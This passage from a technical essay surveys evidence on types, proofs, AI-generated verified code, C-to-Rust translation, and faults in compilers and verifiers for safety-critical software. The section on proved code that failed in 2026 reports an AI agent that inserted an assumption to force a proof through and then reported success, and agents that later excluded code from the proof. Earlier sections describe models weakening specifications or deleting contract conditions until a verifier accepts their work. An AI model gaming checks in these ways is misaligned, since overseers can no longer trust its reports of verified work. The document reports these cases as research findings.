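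Many readers took this as evidence for static types, although Ruby and Clojure do not have them. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) obtained the data and tried to reproduce the result. Repeating the original analysis, they found a statistically significant association with bugs for ten languages instead of eleven. Cleaning the data reduced the number to seven. They then asked independent developers to check a sample of the supposed bug fixes, and estimated that 36 per cent were not bug fixes. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, applied to 17 languages that made no difference, would on average flag about one of them. After all the corrections, four languages remained, with effects that they call "exceedingly small".

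In their *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019), Ray, Devanbu and Filkov pointed out that they had claimed only a weak association and had warned that it might reflect the kind of people who choose each language. That is fair, but the warning had little effect. Berger and colleagues found that 26 of the 30 citations that discussed the findings were worded as if the language caused the difference.

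*To Type or Not to Type* (2022), a later paper with the same main title as Gao's, compared TypeScript projects with JavaScript ones. Bug fixes made up 20.6 per cent of the changes in the TypeScript projects and 12.6 per cent in the JavaScript ones. A team that looks for faults and records every repair will have more bug fixes than a careless team with the same code, so it would be rash to conclude from these figures that types cause bugs.

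Totals like these could hide even a large benefit. Memory errors made up about 5 per cent of the bugs in Ray's study, according to a part of the analysis that Berger and colleagues could not repeat. If a language eliminated all of them, a project with that mix would still have about 95 per cent of its bug fixes, and the change would be hard to detect with a method that mislabels a third of its data. Google could detect Rust's effect in Android because it counted memory errors separately.

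### Timing programmers

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the languages, which avoids the problem of who chooses which one. In *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Stefan Hanenberg had 49 students spend about 27 hours writing a parser, a program that analyses the structure of a text. Some used a language with static types and others used a version of it without them. Static types made no overall difference to development time.

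Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues got a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (2014). They had 33 people work on existing programs in Java, which has static types, and Groovy, which does not require them. Static types reduced the time people needed to use undocumented code and to fix type errors, but did not help them fix semantic errors, where the program runs but does the wrong thing.

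The research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) describes a 2015 study that tested the source of this benefit and concluded that it came from the types themselves, not from the better completions an editor can suggest when it knows the types.

These experiments suggest that types help people find their way around unfamiliar code, which has some value in safety-critical software because engineers may have to maintain it for decades. But the participants worked for hours on small programs, and the researchers mostly measured time. Such an experiment could detect the benefit of a type that saves ten minutes on a task, but would probably miss the benefit of one that prevents a single overdose in ten years.

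### Forcing a language model to obey the types

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text that it picks one after another. Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a tool that inspects each new token and works out whether the unfinished program could still become a well-typed one. If it could not, the tool discards the token and the model picks another. This function is one of the results:

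```typescript
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
    for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
        if (n % i === 0) return i;
    }
    return 1;
}
```

The model originally left out `return 1`, so the function would have returned nothing for some inputs. The first line declares that the function returns a number, so the tool made the model continue until it supplied one. The model generated 1, but `return 7` would also have satisfied the type rules.

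Mündler and colleagues tested six openly available models, with between 2 and 34 billion parameters, on two sets of short programming exercises. The tool reduced compile errors by 74.8 per cent on one set and 56.0 per cent on the other. On average, the models solved only 3.5 per cent more exercises on the first attempt.

The results for Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six models, show why the second figure is so much smaller. On the first set, the tool cut its compile errors from 17 to 2, and the share of exercises solved rose from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent. More than 18 per cent of its answers were still wrong, and almost all of those were well typed. Across both sets, 15 of the 21 Qwen programs that compiled only with the tool also passed their tests, so the gain was small because few programs had failed to compile in the first place.

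These models were small even in 2025, and stronger models now make fewer compile errors. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.51 per cent of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust on its first attempt, so compile errors and all other mistakes together accounted for at most 2.5 per cent. A type checker still guarantees that type errors are caught, but a strong model makes few of them on problems of this size.

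### When the model also writes a proof

A proof can cover mistakes that ordinary types miss. It requires a specification, a program, and an argument that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, written so that a proof checker such as Lean or Verus can verify it. Benchmarks differ in how much of this an AI model must write. According to a comparison in *P³* (2026), the model writes only the proof in DafnyBench, the program and proof for a given specification in AlgoVeri, and the specification, program, and proof in VERINA and CLEVER.

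Scores for writing proofs have risen so fast that many published figures are already of historical interest only:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | 4.9% (OpenAI's o3) | 84.7% or more (four agent systems) |
| VeriContest, about 1,000 problems | 13.82% (GPT-5.5) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The earlier scores come from *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) and from Xie and colleagues, who gave each model one attempt. The later systems were agents, which could run the checker, read its error messages and revise their work. Being able to revise makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 48.5 per cent of a sample of 200 problems when Xie and colleagues let it revise its proofs up to ten times.

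*Eureka* (2026) gives the later VERINA scores. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the VeriContest result in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean and had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 resulting theorems. This took about 35 hours, and the median cost was $1.20 per proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports a system that solved all 100 tasks in a subset of another benchmark, VeriSoftBench.

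The labour of writing proofs has been a serious obstacle to verifying software as large as a pump controller. These results suggest that this obstacle is becoming much smaller. But the programs tested are still short, with a median of 33 lines in VeriContest, and in the runs that reached 100 per cent, the agents received a ready-made specification.

### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose the specification for a list-sorting routine requires only that the output be in increasing order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give this example in *claimcheck*. They also assembled 182 program contracts that the verifier accepts even though none of them match their English descriptions.

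Models write specifications like this fairly often. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model asserting that a list's length is at least 0, which is true whether or not the program is correct. In the VeriContest study, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57.16 per cent of the problems, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so for 27.24 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 6.76 per cent on the complete task of writing the specification, program and proof. Given the agents' success with ready-made specifications, that last figure is out of date for proofs, but not necessarily for specifications.

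Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*. They gave four models 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python, and had each model verify its programs against specifications it had written itself. A separate procedure then compared each specification with a hidden list of everything the task required. On average, 71 per cent of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44 per cent passed with a specification that covered the whole list. More than a third of the verified programs had therefore been checked against an incomplete specification.

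Claude Sonnet 5 did best of the four, and even its results varied widely by language:

| Language | Programs verified | Verified against a complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| C | 73 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Java | 90 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Rust | 96 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Python | 79 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

C specifications have to state which parts of memory a routine may touch as well as what it computes, so there is more to leave out. The comparison may be slightly harsh, because a specification that the procedure could not interpret scored zero even if it was adequate.

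Counting verified programs can reward incomplete specifications, because more complete ones are harder to satisfy. When Qian and colleagues had the model Kimi-K2.7-Code list every constraint before writing its Rust specifications, coverage of the requirements rose from 70 to 76 per cent, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. A model that repairs its work until the verifier accepts it can also delete the condition it failed to prove. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) found that automatic repair improved results only when the system stopped the model from erasing the parts of a contract that specify what the program should do.

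Carefully prepared specifications contain mistakes too. Xie and colleagues had experts review the specifications in VeriContest, then tested them against wrong answers and found that 60 accepted some. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its specification allowed the answer −9 and −8. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports faults in 16 of VERINA's 189 reference specifications and 18 of CLEVER's 161. Harmonic, an AI company, reports in *Aristotle Learns to Code* that its system proved 160 of the VERINA specifications correct and 23 false. A score of around 84.7 per cent (160 of 189) may therefore be close to the highest possible on that version of the benchmark.

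Random testing on a laptop exposed 13 of the problems in VERINA in nine minutes. In a different method, by Amster and colleagues, one model translates the specification back into English without access to the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. The first model isn't given the request because a model that has just processed "remove the front element" tends to misread a contract that removes the last element as meaning the same thing. On contracts written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the method caught 94.5 per cent of the faulty contracts and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the good ones.

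Tests with deliberately wrong answers and a blind translation back into English both look worthwhile for a device maker, but they can only check a specification against what somebody asked for. If the request for the painkiller pump leaves out the daily limit, the specification, the proof and the back-translation will all leave it out too, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Translating C into Rust

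The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on automatic translation of C into Rust because so much existing software is written in C. Translation gives researchers an unusually clear test, since the original program shows what the translated one should do.

In 2025 many translations from C to Rust still failed to compile. *SafeTrans* (2025) found that GPT-4o translated 54 per cent of 2,653 C programs correctly without help, and that compile errors were the most common failure for all six models it tested. Later systems produce code that compiles much more reliably. Rustine, the system in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), produced code that compiled for all 23 of its projects, but only ten passed all their tests without human repairs. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a JavaScript interpreter translated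 into safe Rust passed 83.91 per cent of the 9,853 official conformance tests that the C version passed.

Those tests were at least independent of the translation process. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, examined what happens when each system's developers rely on their own check. He took the published output of eleven systems, ran the C and Rust versions on the same newly generated inputs, and counted a difference only where the behaviour of the C program was well defined. All eleven had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. One of them was meant to calculate the *n*th hexagonal number, which is *n*(2*n* − 1):

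```rust
for i in 1..=n {
    result += i * 2 - 1;
}
```

This loop adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*², so for *n* = 3 the Rust returns 9, while the C program returns 15. Both results are integers, and the translation is entirely safe Rust. A translation of the command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when the user had asked for the last three bytes.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the defect. The hexagonal number function had even passed a model checker, a tool that is supposed to examine every possible input up to some limit. The developers had set the tool up incorrectly, so it never reached the comparison it was meant to prove. Hassnain found the same problem in all 90 of that system's recorded model-checker passes. These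 passes have a similar weakness to the sorting specification, because a comparison that is never reached cannot fail.

Some of the 160 defects are less serious than they sound. A third appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs, and in a dozen cases the Rust matched a bug fix or an expected answer rather than the C code's behaviour. But there are probably more defects than Hassnain found. When he planted bugs in working translations, his tests caught only 20 per cent of them for one system and 91 per cent for another. Several of the systems date from 2024 and 2025, and current models might do better.

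A manufacturer that translates an existing pump's C code into Rust would gain memory safety but could lose behaviour that years of use had shown to be right. Unusual inputs deserve the most attention, because when a program has run for a decade, its developers have often added the code that handles them in response to individual incidents.

### Faults too rare to sample

All of these designs count only mistakes that somebody could find or provoke in a reasonable time. The Airbus fault behind Qantas flight 72 caused one accident in more than 28 million flight hours, and the UK's flight planning system handled about 15 million plans before one stopped it. If one in 10,000 public bugs were that rare in use, a random sample of 400 would have only a 4 per cent chance of containing any. VeriContest uses an average of about 246 tests per problem to judge programs. Bug counts also ignore severity,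 so a misplaced button counts as much as a fault that causes a massive overdose.

The share of dangerous faults that types prevent in a certified aircraft or medical device may therefore differ from 15 per cent. Years of extra review and testing remove many of the faults that types catch most easily, so types could catch a smaller share of those that remain. The share could also be larger, because the engineers may use ranges, units and distinct types that Gao's JavaScript projects lacked. These studies do not show which effect is larger.

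Proofs have the advantage of covering every input that the specification allows, including the one flight plan that stopped the UK's system. But a contest problem fully states what counts as a right answer, whereas the A330's stated requirement covered only drifting sensors. A model that faithfully formalised that requirement would have left out the repeated spikes.

A better measurement would apply Gao's method to faults found after a system was certified. Researchers would restore the old code, add the types an engineer would have had reason to write at the time, and record how many faults the compiler caught and how severe each one was. They would need source code and fault records, which manufacturers seldom publish. Even the inquiry into Qantas 72, one of the most thorough available, described the faulty algorithm in words and diagrams rather than source code.

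## Studies of faults in compilers and in formally verified software

The studies in the previous section counted mistakes that a type checker or proof checker catches when it works properly. Checkers are also programs, and they have faults. They also depend on assumptions that they do not check, such as how the processor or code in another language behaves. Researchers have looked for both kinds of failure in ordinary compilers and in software with a full proof of correctness.

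### A hole in Rust's type checker

A reference in Rust is the address of a value stored somewhere else. Every reference has a lifetime, the part of the program during which the value is sure to exist, and the compiler rejects code that could use the reference afterwards. The lifetime `'static` covers the program's whole run. These two functions defeat the check without any `unsafe` code:

```rust
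fn extend<'a>(v: &'a i32, extra: &'static &'a i32) -> &'static i32 {
    v
}

fn cheat<'a>(v: &'a i32) -> &'static i32 {
    let f: fn(&'a i32, _) -> &'static i32 = extend;
    f(v, &&0)
}
```

Both functions take a reference `v` with some lifetime `'a` and return the same reference labelled as permanent. In `extend` this is legitimate because the second parameter is a permanent reference to a reference with lifetime `'a`. Anything a permanent reference points to must be permanent too, so the compiler infers that `'a` lasts for the whole run. Rust programmers call such a conclusion an implied bound. When other code calls `extend` directly, the compiler checks that the bound holds.

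`cheat` first stores `extend` in a variable, and the compiler fails to check the implied bound at that point. As a result, `cheat` will relabel any reference as permanent:

```rust
let rate;
{
    let x = 13;
    rate = cheat(&x);
}
println!("{}", rate);
```

The variable `x` no longer exists after the inner closing brace, so the last line reads memory that may already hold something else. If `rate` controlled a pump, the pump could run at whatever value was in that memory.

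A developer first reported this fault in 2015. Sim, Ryu and Hong tested version 1.93.0 of the compiler, then the latest, for *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, and it still accepted the code. The compiler does reject the assignment if the programmer writes the bound explicitly.

### Thirty reports

Sim and his colleagues began with 969 reports from the compiler's public issue tracker, filed between January 2022 and September 2025 under 14 labels related to type checking. They removed feature requests, documentation errors, compiler crashes and experimental features, which left 320. They read these and kept the 27 that included code the compiler allegedly should have rejected. They then removed four duplicates and added seven reports from an earlier study that their filters had missed, for a total of 30.

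Most of the 30 are less serious than the example above. In one, the compiler skips a lifetime check on an array of length zero, which contains no references. Seventeen are inconsistencies of this sort, where the compiler accepts one program and rejects a similar one. Only the eleven that can lead to memory errors clearly break type soundness as the theorem defines it.

Seven of those 11 issues involve implied bounds, six involve trait objects, and only one involves neither. A trait is a set of operations that a type provides. A trait object lets a program use a value through those operations without knowing its exact type until run time. The compiler generates some definitions for trait objects, and it should reject a program whose own definitions conflict with them. In one issue it kept both definitions, so one part of the program could treat a reference as permanent while another treated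 it as short-lived.

The computer-checked proofs about Rust's design could not have revealed the problem with implied bounds because, according to Sim and colleagues, the existing formal models of Rust's borrowing rules leave implied bounds out. The proofs hold for those models, but the compiler implements a larger language.

On average, 1,291 days passed between the release that introduced a fault and the first report of it. The longest gap was 3,552 days, nearly ten years. Developers had fixed seven of the 11 memory issues by version 1.93.0.

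AddressSanitizer, which adds memory checks to a compiled program, and Miri, an interpreter that checks for undefined behaviour, detected all 11 when the researchers ran the reported programs. Both tools work only if a test runs the faulty code. Tools that examine the types did worse. The experimental trait checker Chalk found the right problem in two of seven issues that affected traits. Another tool, a-mir-formality, models the whole type system, but it covered so little of Rust that it could express only five of the 30 programs, and it rejected three.

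*An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined 571 closed reports from 2022 to 2024 and confirmed 301 bugs. About 40 per cent made the compiler crash, which is harmless to patients and passengers because a crashed compiler produces no program. In another 26 per cent, the compiler wrongly accepted or rejected code. Sim and colleagues counted only 22 of the 301 as soundness bugs. Existing test tools had found about 6 per cent of the bugs that did not cause a crash, and none of the soundness bugs.

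Sim and colleagues had independently selected only four of those 22 reports. The overlap is small partly because Liu and colleagues included experimental features, but there are probably more such bugs that neither team found.

### Would ordinary code trigger one?

A programmer is very unlikely to write `cheat` by accident, because it requires adding a parameter that serves only to imply a bound, storing the function in a variable, and then using the result after the original value is gone. Other issues on the list require similarly strange combinations of features, which is presumably why they lasted so long despite so many users. Xu and colleagues found that only one of 186 memory-safety bugs in Rust software came from the compiler.

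These faults are silent, so some programs may contain one that nobody has noticed. But they are probably uncommon in practice, because Android's 5 million lines of Rust have produced only one potential vulnerability, which came from unsafe code.

Someone could deliberately use `cheat` to hide a memory error in a published package, and a reviewer who searched the package for the word `unsafe` would find nothing.

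### Promises the compiler cannot check

Language features that let programmers bypass the compiler's checks cause far more trouble than flaws in the checker itself. When programmers use these features, the compiler relies on assumptions it hasn't verified. In a Rust `unsafe` block, for example, the programmer might assume that a memory address is valid. Rust programmers customarily justify such assumptions in a comment headed "SAFETY", but the compiler ignores comments.

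*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an ongoing effort to replace some of the library's SAFETY comments with proofs. The effort has so far found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, which suggests that its testing was already good. It did find incorrect SAFETY comments and functions that should have been marked `unsafe` but were not. Code that relied on a wrong comment could have been unsafe even though the library function worked as written.

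Calls to code in another language involve a similar promise. A Rust program that reads an altimeter through an existing C library needs a declaration like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn read_altitude() -> i32;
}
```

The Rust compiler does not examine the C function. If the function actually returns a floating-point number, the program will normally still compile, and `read_altitude` will return a meaningless value typed as a 32-bit integer. The programmer has written this abstraction mismatch into the types.

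An Ada programmer who suppresses a check is promising that it would never have failed. A proof can justify that promise. For SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof, the tool GNATprove can show that a converted value will always fit its new type. A working draft of ISO's *Guidance to avoiding vulnerabilities in programming languages* (2021) mentions using the SPARK analyser in this way. But if the proof rests on a false assumption, there is no longer a run-time check to detect the error.

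### A verified compiler under random testing

Even when the type checker is right, the compiler may translate a correct program into incorrect machine code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested for such errors with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result under the C standard. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong.

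Over three years, researchers testing C compilers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. Switching off optimisation is a common precaution and helps, but four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation off. Rust's compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code, and the usual Ada compiler, GNAT, is part of GCC.

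*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes a disagreement about whether compiler bugs found with random programs matter. Some engineers think every such bug could eventually cause serious harm, while others expect developers' tests and heavy everyday use to expose the serious ones anyway. The second view is reasonable for a mature compiler and non-critical software. It is weaker for a device maker that writes embedded code, uses rare compiler settings or generates code automatically. Yang and colleagues name all three as ways to leave a compiler's well-tested paths. GCC's developers also classed 25 of the reported bugs as serious enough to delay a release.

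The exception was CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages come with a machine-checked proof that they preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found errors there too, but only around the edges:

- The early stage that interprets the C source had no proof, and it contained six bugs that produced wrong code. For instance, `-1 <= (1 && x)` is always true, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. CompCert returned false.
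- The formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a signed number, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 in it. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns instructions into bits, would reject such a number, and it did.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages after about six years of processor time spent on testing, whereas the other compilers had most of their bugs in those stages. They did report bugs in an early stage of CompCert, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to cover some of that stage.

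This experiment is some of the best evidence that proofs work, because the researchers applied the same test to proved and unproved code and tried hard to break both. However, it did not test how well CompCert handled floating-point arithmetic, which matters for the pump calculation, because Csmith did not generate any.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree even if messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The protocols for this are hard to get right, and all three systems had proofs about theirs. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

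| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crash of the prover counted as a successful proof |
| Code connecting the proved part to the outside world | 11 | Verdi expected one read from the network to return a whole request |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The specification bug in IronFleet had not caused a failure, because the program did discard duplicate requests. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, the program still passed verification. Carrying out a request such as "give one dose" twice could be serious. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to say so. An engineer who read only that the system was verified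 would not have known that they were responsible for removing duplicates.

The prover fault is more disturbing because it made IronFleet's build tool accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The tool ran the verifier on each file and read its output only as far as the line that gave the number of errors. When the prover crashed, that number was zero, and the tool missed the crash message because it came after that line. IronFleet's own distribution triggered the crash because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

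Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of the crashes happened in code generated from a routine whose proof covered its output but not its memory use. The routine called itself once for every entry that another server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three verified prototypes and found none in the protocols, which is impressive. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Those 12 were only about 2 per cent of the 555 reports they sampled, however. Many more concerned data storage and management tools, which the prototypes mostly lacked. Verification had removed a difficult and dangerous kind of bug, but a working product contains a great deal of other code.

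### What SPARK proves

GNATprove turns every run-time check in SPARK code into a statement to prove before the program runs. For the conversion `Feet (Reading)` it has to show that `Reading` is between −32,768 and 32,767. If it cannot, the programmer may strengthen the code or insert an assumption:

```ada
pragma Assume (Reading in -32_768 .. 32_767);
Altitude := Feet (Reading);
```

The proof now succeeds, whatever the sensor does. Programmers can legitimately use `Assume` to state a fact about the world that the tool cannot verify, but they can also easily use it to suppress a warning.

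Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, divides SPARK's guarantees into three strengths. The weakest covers data flow, for example that no variable is read before it has a value. The next is the absence of run-time errors such as overflow. The strongest is functional correctness, meaning the code does what its specification states. "Proved in SPARK" can refer to any of these. Stone, the lowest assurance level in AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, means only that the code belongs to the SPARK subset, so it can still raise run-time errors.

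SPARK programs usually contain some code outside the proof, such as a device driver in C. AdaCore (2014) explains that one unproved routine can invalidate the proofs of routines that depend on it. Suppose a proved controller calls a C function whose contract specifies a positive concentration as the result. GNATprove assumes that the result is positive, so if the function returns 0, the controller's proof no longer applies. AdaCore proposed that the tools should report each assumption so that engineers could test it.

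The proof also concerns the source code, and Philipp notes that the compiler that translated his code has not itself been proved correct. ISO's *Draft SPARK Annex* (2011) says that claims of soundness always rest on assumptions, for example about memory and compiled code, which somebody should validate. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links each assumption in the tool's complete list to the part of the development process meant to satisfy it. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* still leaves some responsibility to others. It requires a review of any ordinary Ada code linked to the proved software, but only assumes that code in other languages follows SPARK's rules for shared data.

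### What seL4 proves

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. A manufacturer could use it to run a pump's dosing program beside its network software, so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other. The seL4 developers have proved that about 10,000 lines of C code behave exactly as the specification states. For some processors they have also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C, and that the specification enforces the separation between programs.

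seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The main items are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, including the management of its caches (small, fast copies of memory)
- devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor

The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. A later proof about the machine code removed that assumption on the processors it covers. According to Heiser (2026), the proofs do not yet extend to kernels that use several processor cores. He also describes an analysis of the kernel's longest possible running time, which neither types nor a proof of functional correctness would provide.

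The developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. They count a defect only where the code departs from its specification, which the proof rules out, so this record shows that the proof checker and the assumptions have been reliable in use. They still run tests to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

The seL4 release notes also report small defects in every class of unverified code. One fault could crash the kernel in versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, but only in unverified configurations that use a particular feature of Intel processors. In July 2026, seL4 (2026) announced the repair of another possible crash, on older ARM processors, where the kernel could attempt cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The proofs assume that cache management is correct. New proofs for further configurations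 exposed some of the other faults repaired in that release. For another release, the seL4 team audited code that the proofs do not cover and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

### Proved code that failed in 2026

Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations for the code, but some of the software was still wrong. One module implemented SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and calculated its encryption keys from four pieces of data joined together. The agent had put two of them in the wrong order. Type checking didn't catch the error because joining byte strings in any order gives another byte string, and the proof didn't catch it because, for this module, it covered only run-time errors. The connection opened normally, and the error appeared when the module exchanged its first encrypted message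 with OpenSSH, an independent program.

An encryption routine had a fault that was easier to miss. The routine packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. It passed the official tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

An agent that could not complete a proof once inserted `pragma Assume` and reported success. Philipp then forbade this use of `Assume` in his instructions, and agents instead excluded code from the proof by marking it as outside SPARK. He could not ban the marking because some routines need it, so he relied on human review.

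lean-zip, a data compression program in the language Lean, failed outside its proofs. AI agents wrote it, and Lean (2026) displays its main theorem, which states that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, within a size limit. A security test described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* ran the program about 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but two faults outside it:

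1. The part that reads ZIP files had no proofs. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.
2. Lean's run-time library, written in C++, added 24 to the requested size of a block of memory. For the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The library then reserved a block of 23 bytes and allowed a far larger amount of data into it.

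The second fault is the Therac-25's Class3 counter again, in a component that every compiled Lean program depends on.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed how to make Lean accept a false proof. Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks each step of a proof, but an optional shortcut called `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the answer. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the logical definition, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed that this proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

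Other verification tools have had comparable faults. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. It also reports cases in which commercial tools that engineers use to check chip designs and approve them for manufacture could be made to prove false statements.

### A shorter list of things to trust

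Defenders of verification accept all this but draw a different conclusion. The seL4 project says that "Assumptions are not limitations or problems", because with a complete list of them, people deciding whether to trust a system have to check a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. Fonseca and colleagues also argue that verification adds redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but a proved property can fail only if a mistake in the specification, the tools or the assumptions also hides the mistake in the code.

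In CompCert, seL4 and the three distributed systems, nearly every fault was in a part that the proof did not claim to cover. Knowing where those parts are reduces the work of testing. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for only the specifications, tools and connecting code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

The reply is weaker where the specification itself is wrong, as in the pump example with 6 instead of 60, because the redundancy disappears. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if a specification misplaces the trust boundary (the line between the parts of a system that may rely on each other and those that may not), a proof will confirm the mistake. It still credits specifications with making somebody state the boundary, and do so earlier than they otherwise would. It also warns that a team under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the proof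 succeeds, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

A list of assumptions may also be incomplete. seL4 states that readers have to trust the developers to have found all the necessary conditions for one part of its reasoning about memory. Even a single assumption, such as "the hardware works correctly", can rule out many kinds of fault. The air data unit on Qantas flight 72 probably broke that assumption, and investigators never found out how.

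Even a complete list of a proof's assumptions helps only if an engineer checks them against the machine in question. With a range proof for Ariane 4's inertial unit, the Ariane 5 engineers would still have had to check a single velocity limit, though not the whole program.

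## How safety standards count language guarantees as evidence

A company that makes aircraft, pumps or cars has to convince an outside party, usually a government authority or an independent assessor working from a written standard, that its software is safe enough. The standards for all three industries let a strict language, a trusted compiler or a proof replace certain tests and coding rules, but they still require separate evidence that the software's requirements are right.

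Each standard grades software by the harm it could do, and a higher grade requires more evidence and costs more. Companies therefore try to fit the most dangerous functions into as little code as possible, according to *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026), a summary of interviews with engineers.

### Aircraft

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five software levels, from E (a failure has no effect on safety) to A (a failure could be catastrophic). It does not prescribe a programming language. It mainly requires developers to trace code to requirements, test every requirement, and measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

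At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which engineers call MC/DC coverage. Here is the painkiller pump from the first section, with its daily limit restored:

```ada
if Hours_Since_Last_Dose >= 4 and Doses_Today < 4 then
   Give_Dose;
end if;
```

Three tests are enough: one in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true, and one in which only the second is true. If the programmer forgets to check the daily limit, only one condition remains, and two tests are enough for the report to show full coverage. A test will expose the omission only if somebody wrote the limit down as a requirement.

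DO-330, the companion document on tools, requires developers to qualify any tool that they use to skip a required step without checking its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for its job. Aircraft developers seldom qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program on the real hardware. At level A, they must also account for machine code that does not correspond to anything in the source. This can include array checks inserted by an Ada or Rust compiler, so a language's protections can add work as well as save it.

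DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets developers replace the tests of a routine with a proof that the routine meets its detailed requirements. Airbus had already done this for some A380 software under the previous version of the standard. Developers must justify the method and every assumption behind the proof, and they must still run tests on the target computer.

DO-178C takes the system's requirements and safety assessment largely as given, because another standard, ARP4754, covers them. Software like the original MCAS, which did what Boeing had specified, could in principle meet every objective in DO-178C.

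### Medical devices

IEC 62304 puts medical software in Class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury. When manufacturers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of failure. Writing a pump's software in Rust therefore cannot lower its class, but a protective measure outside the software can. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the kind of interlock that AECL left out of the Therac-25.

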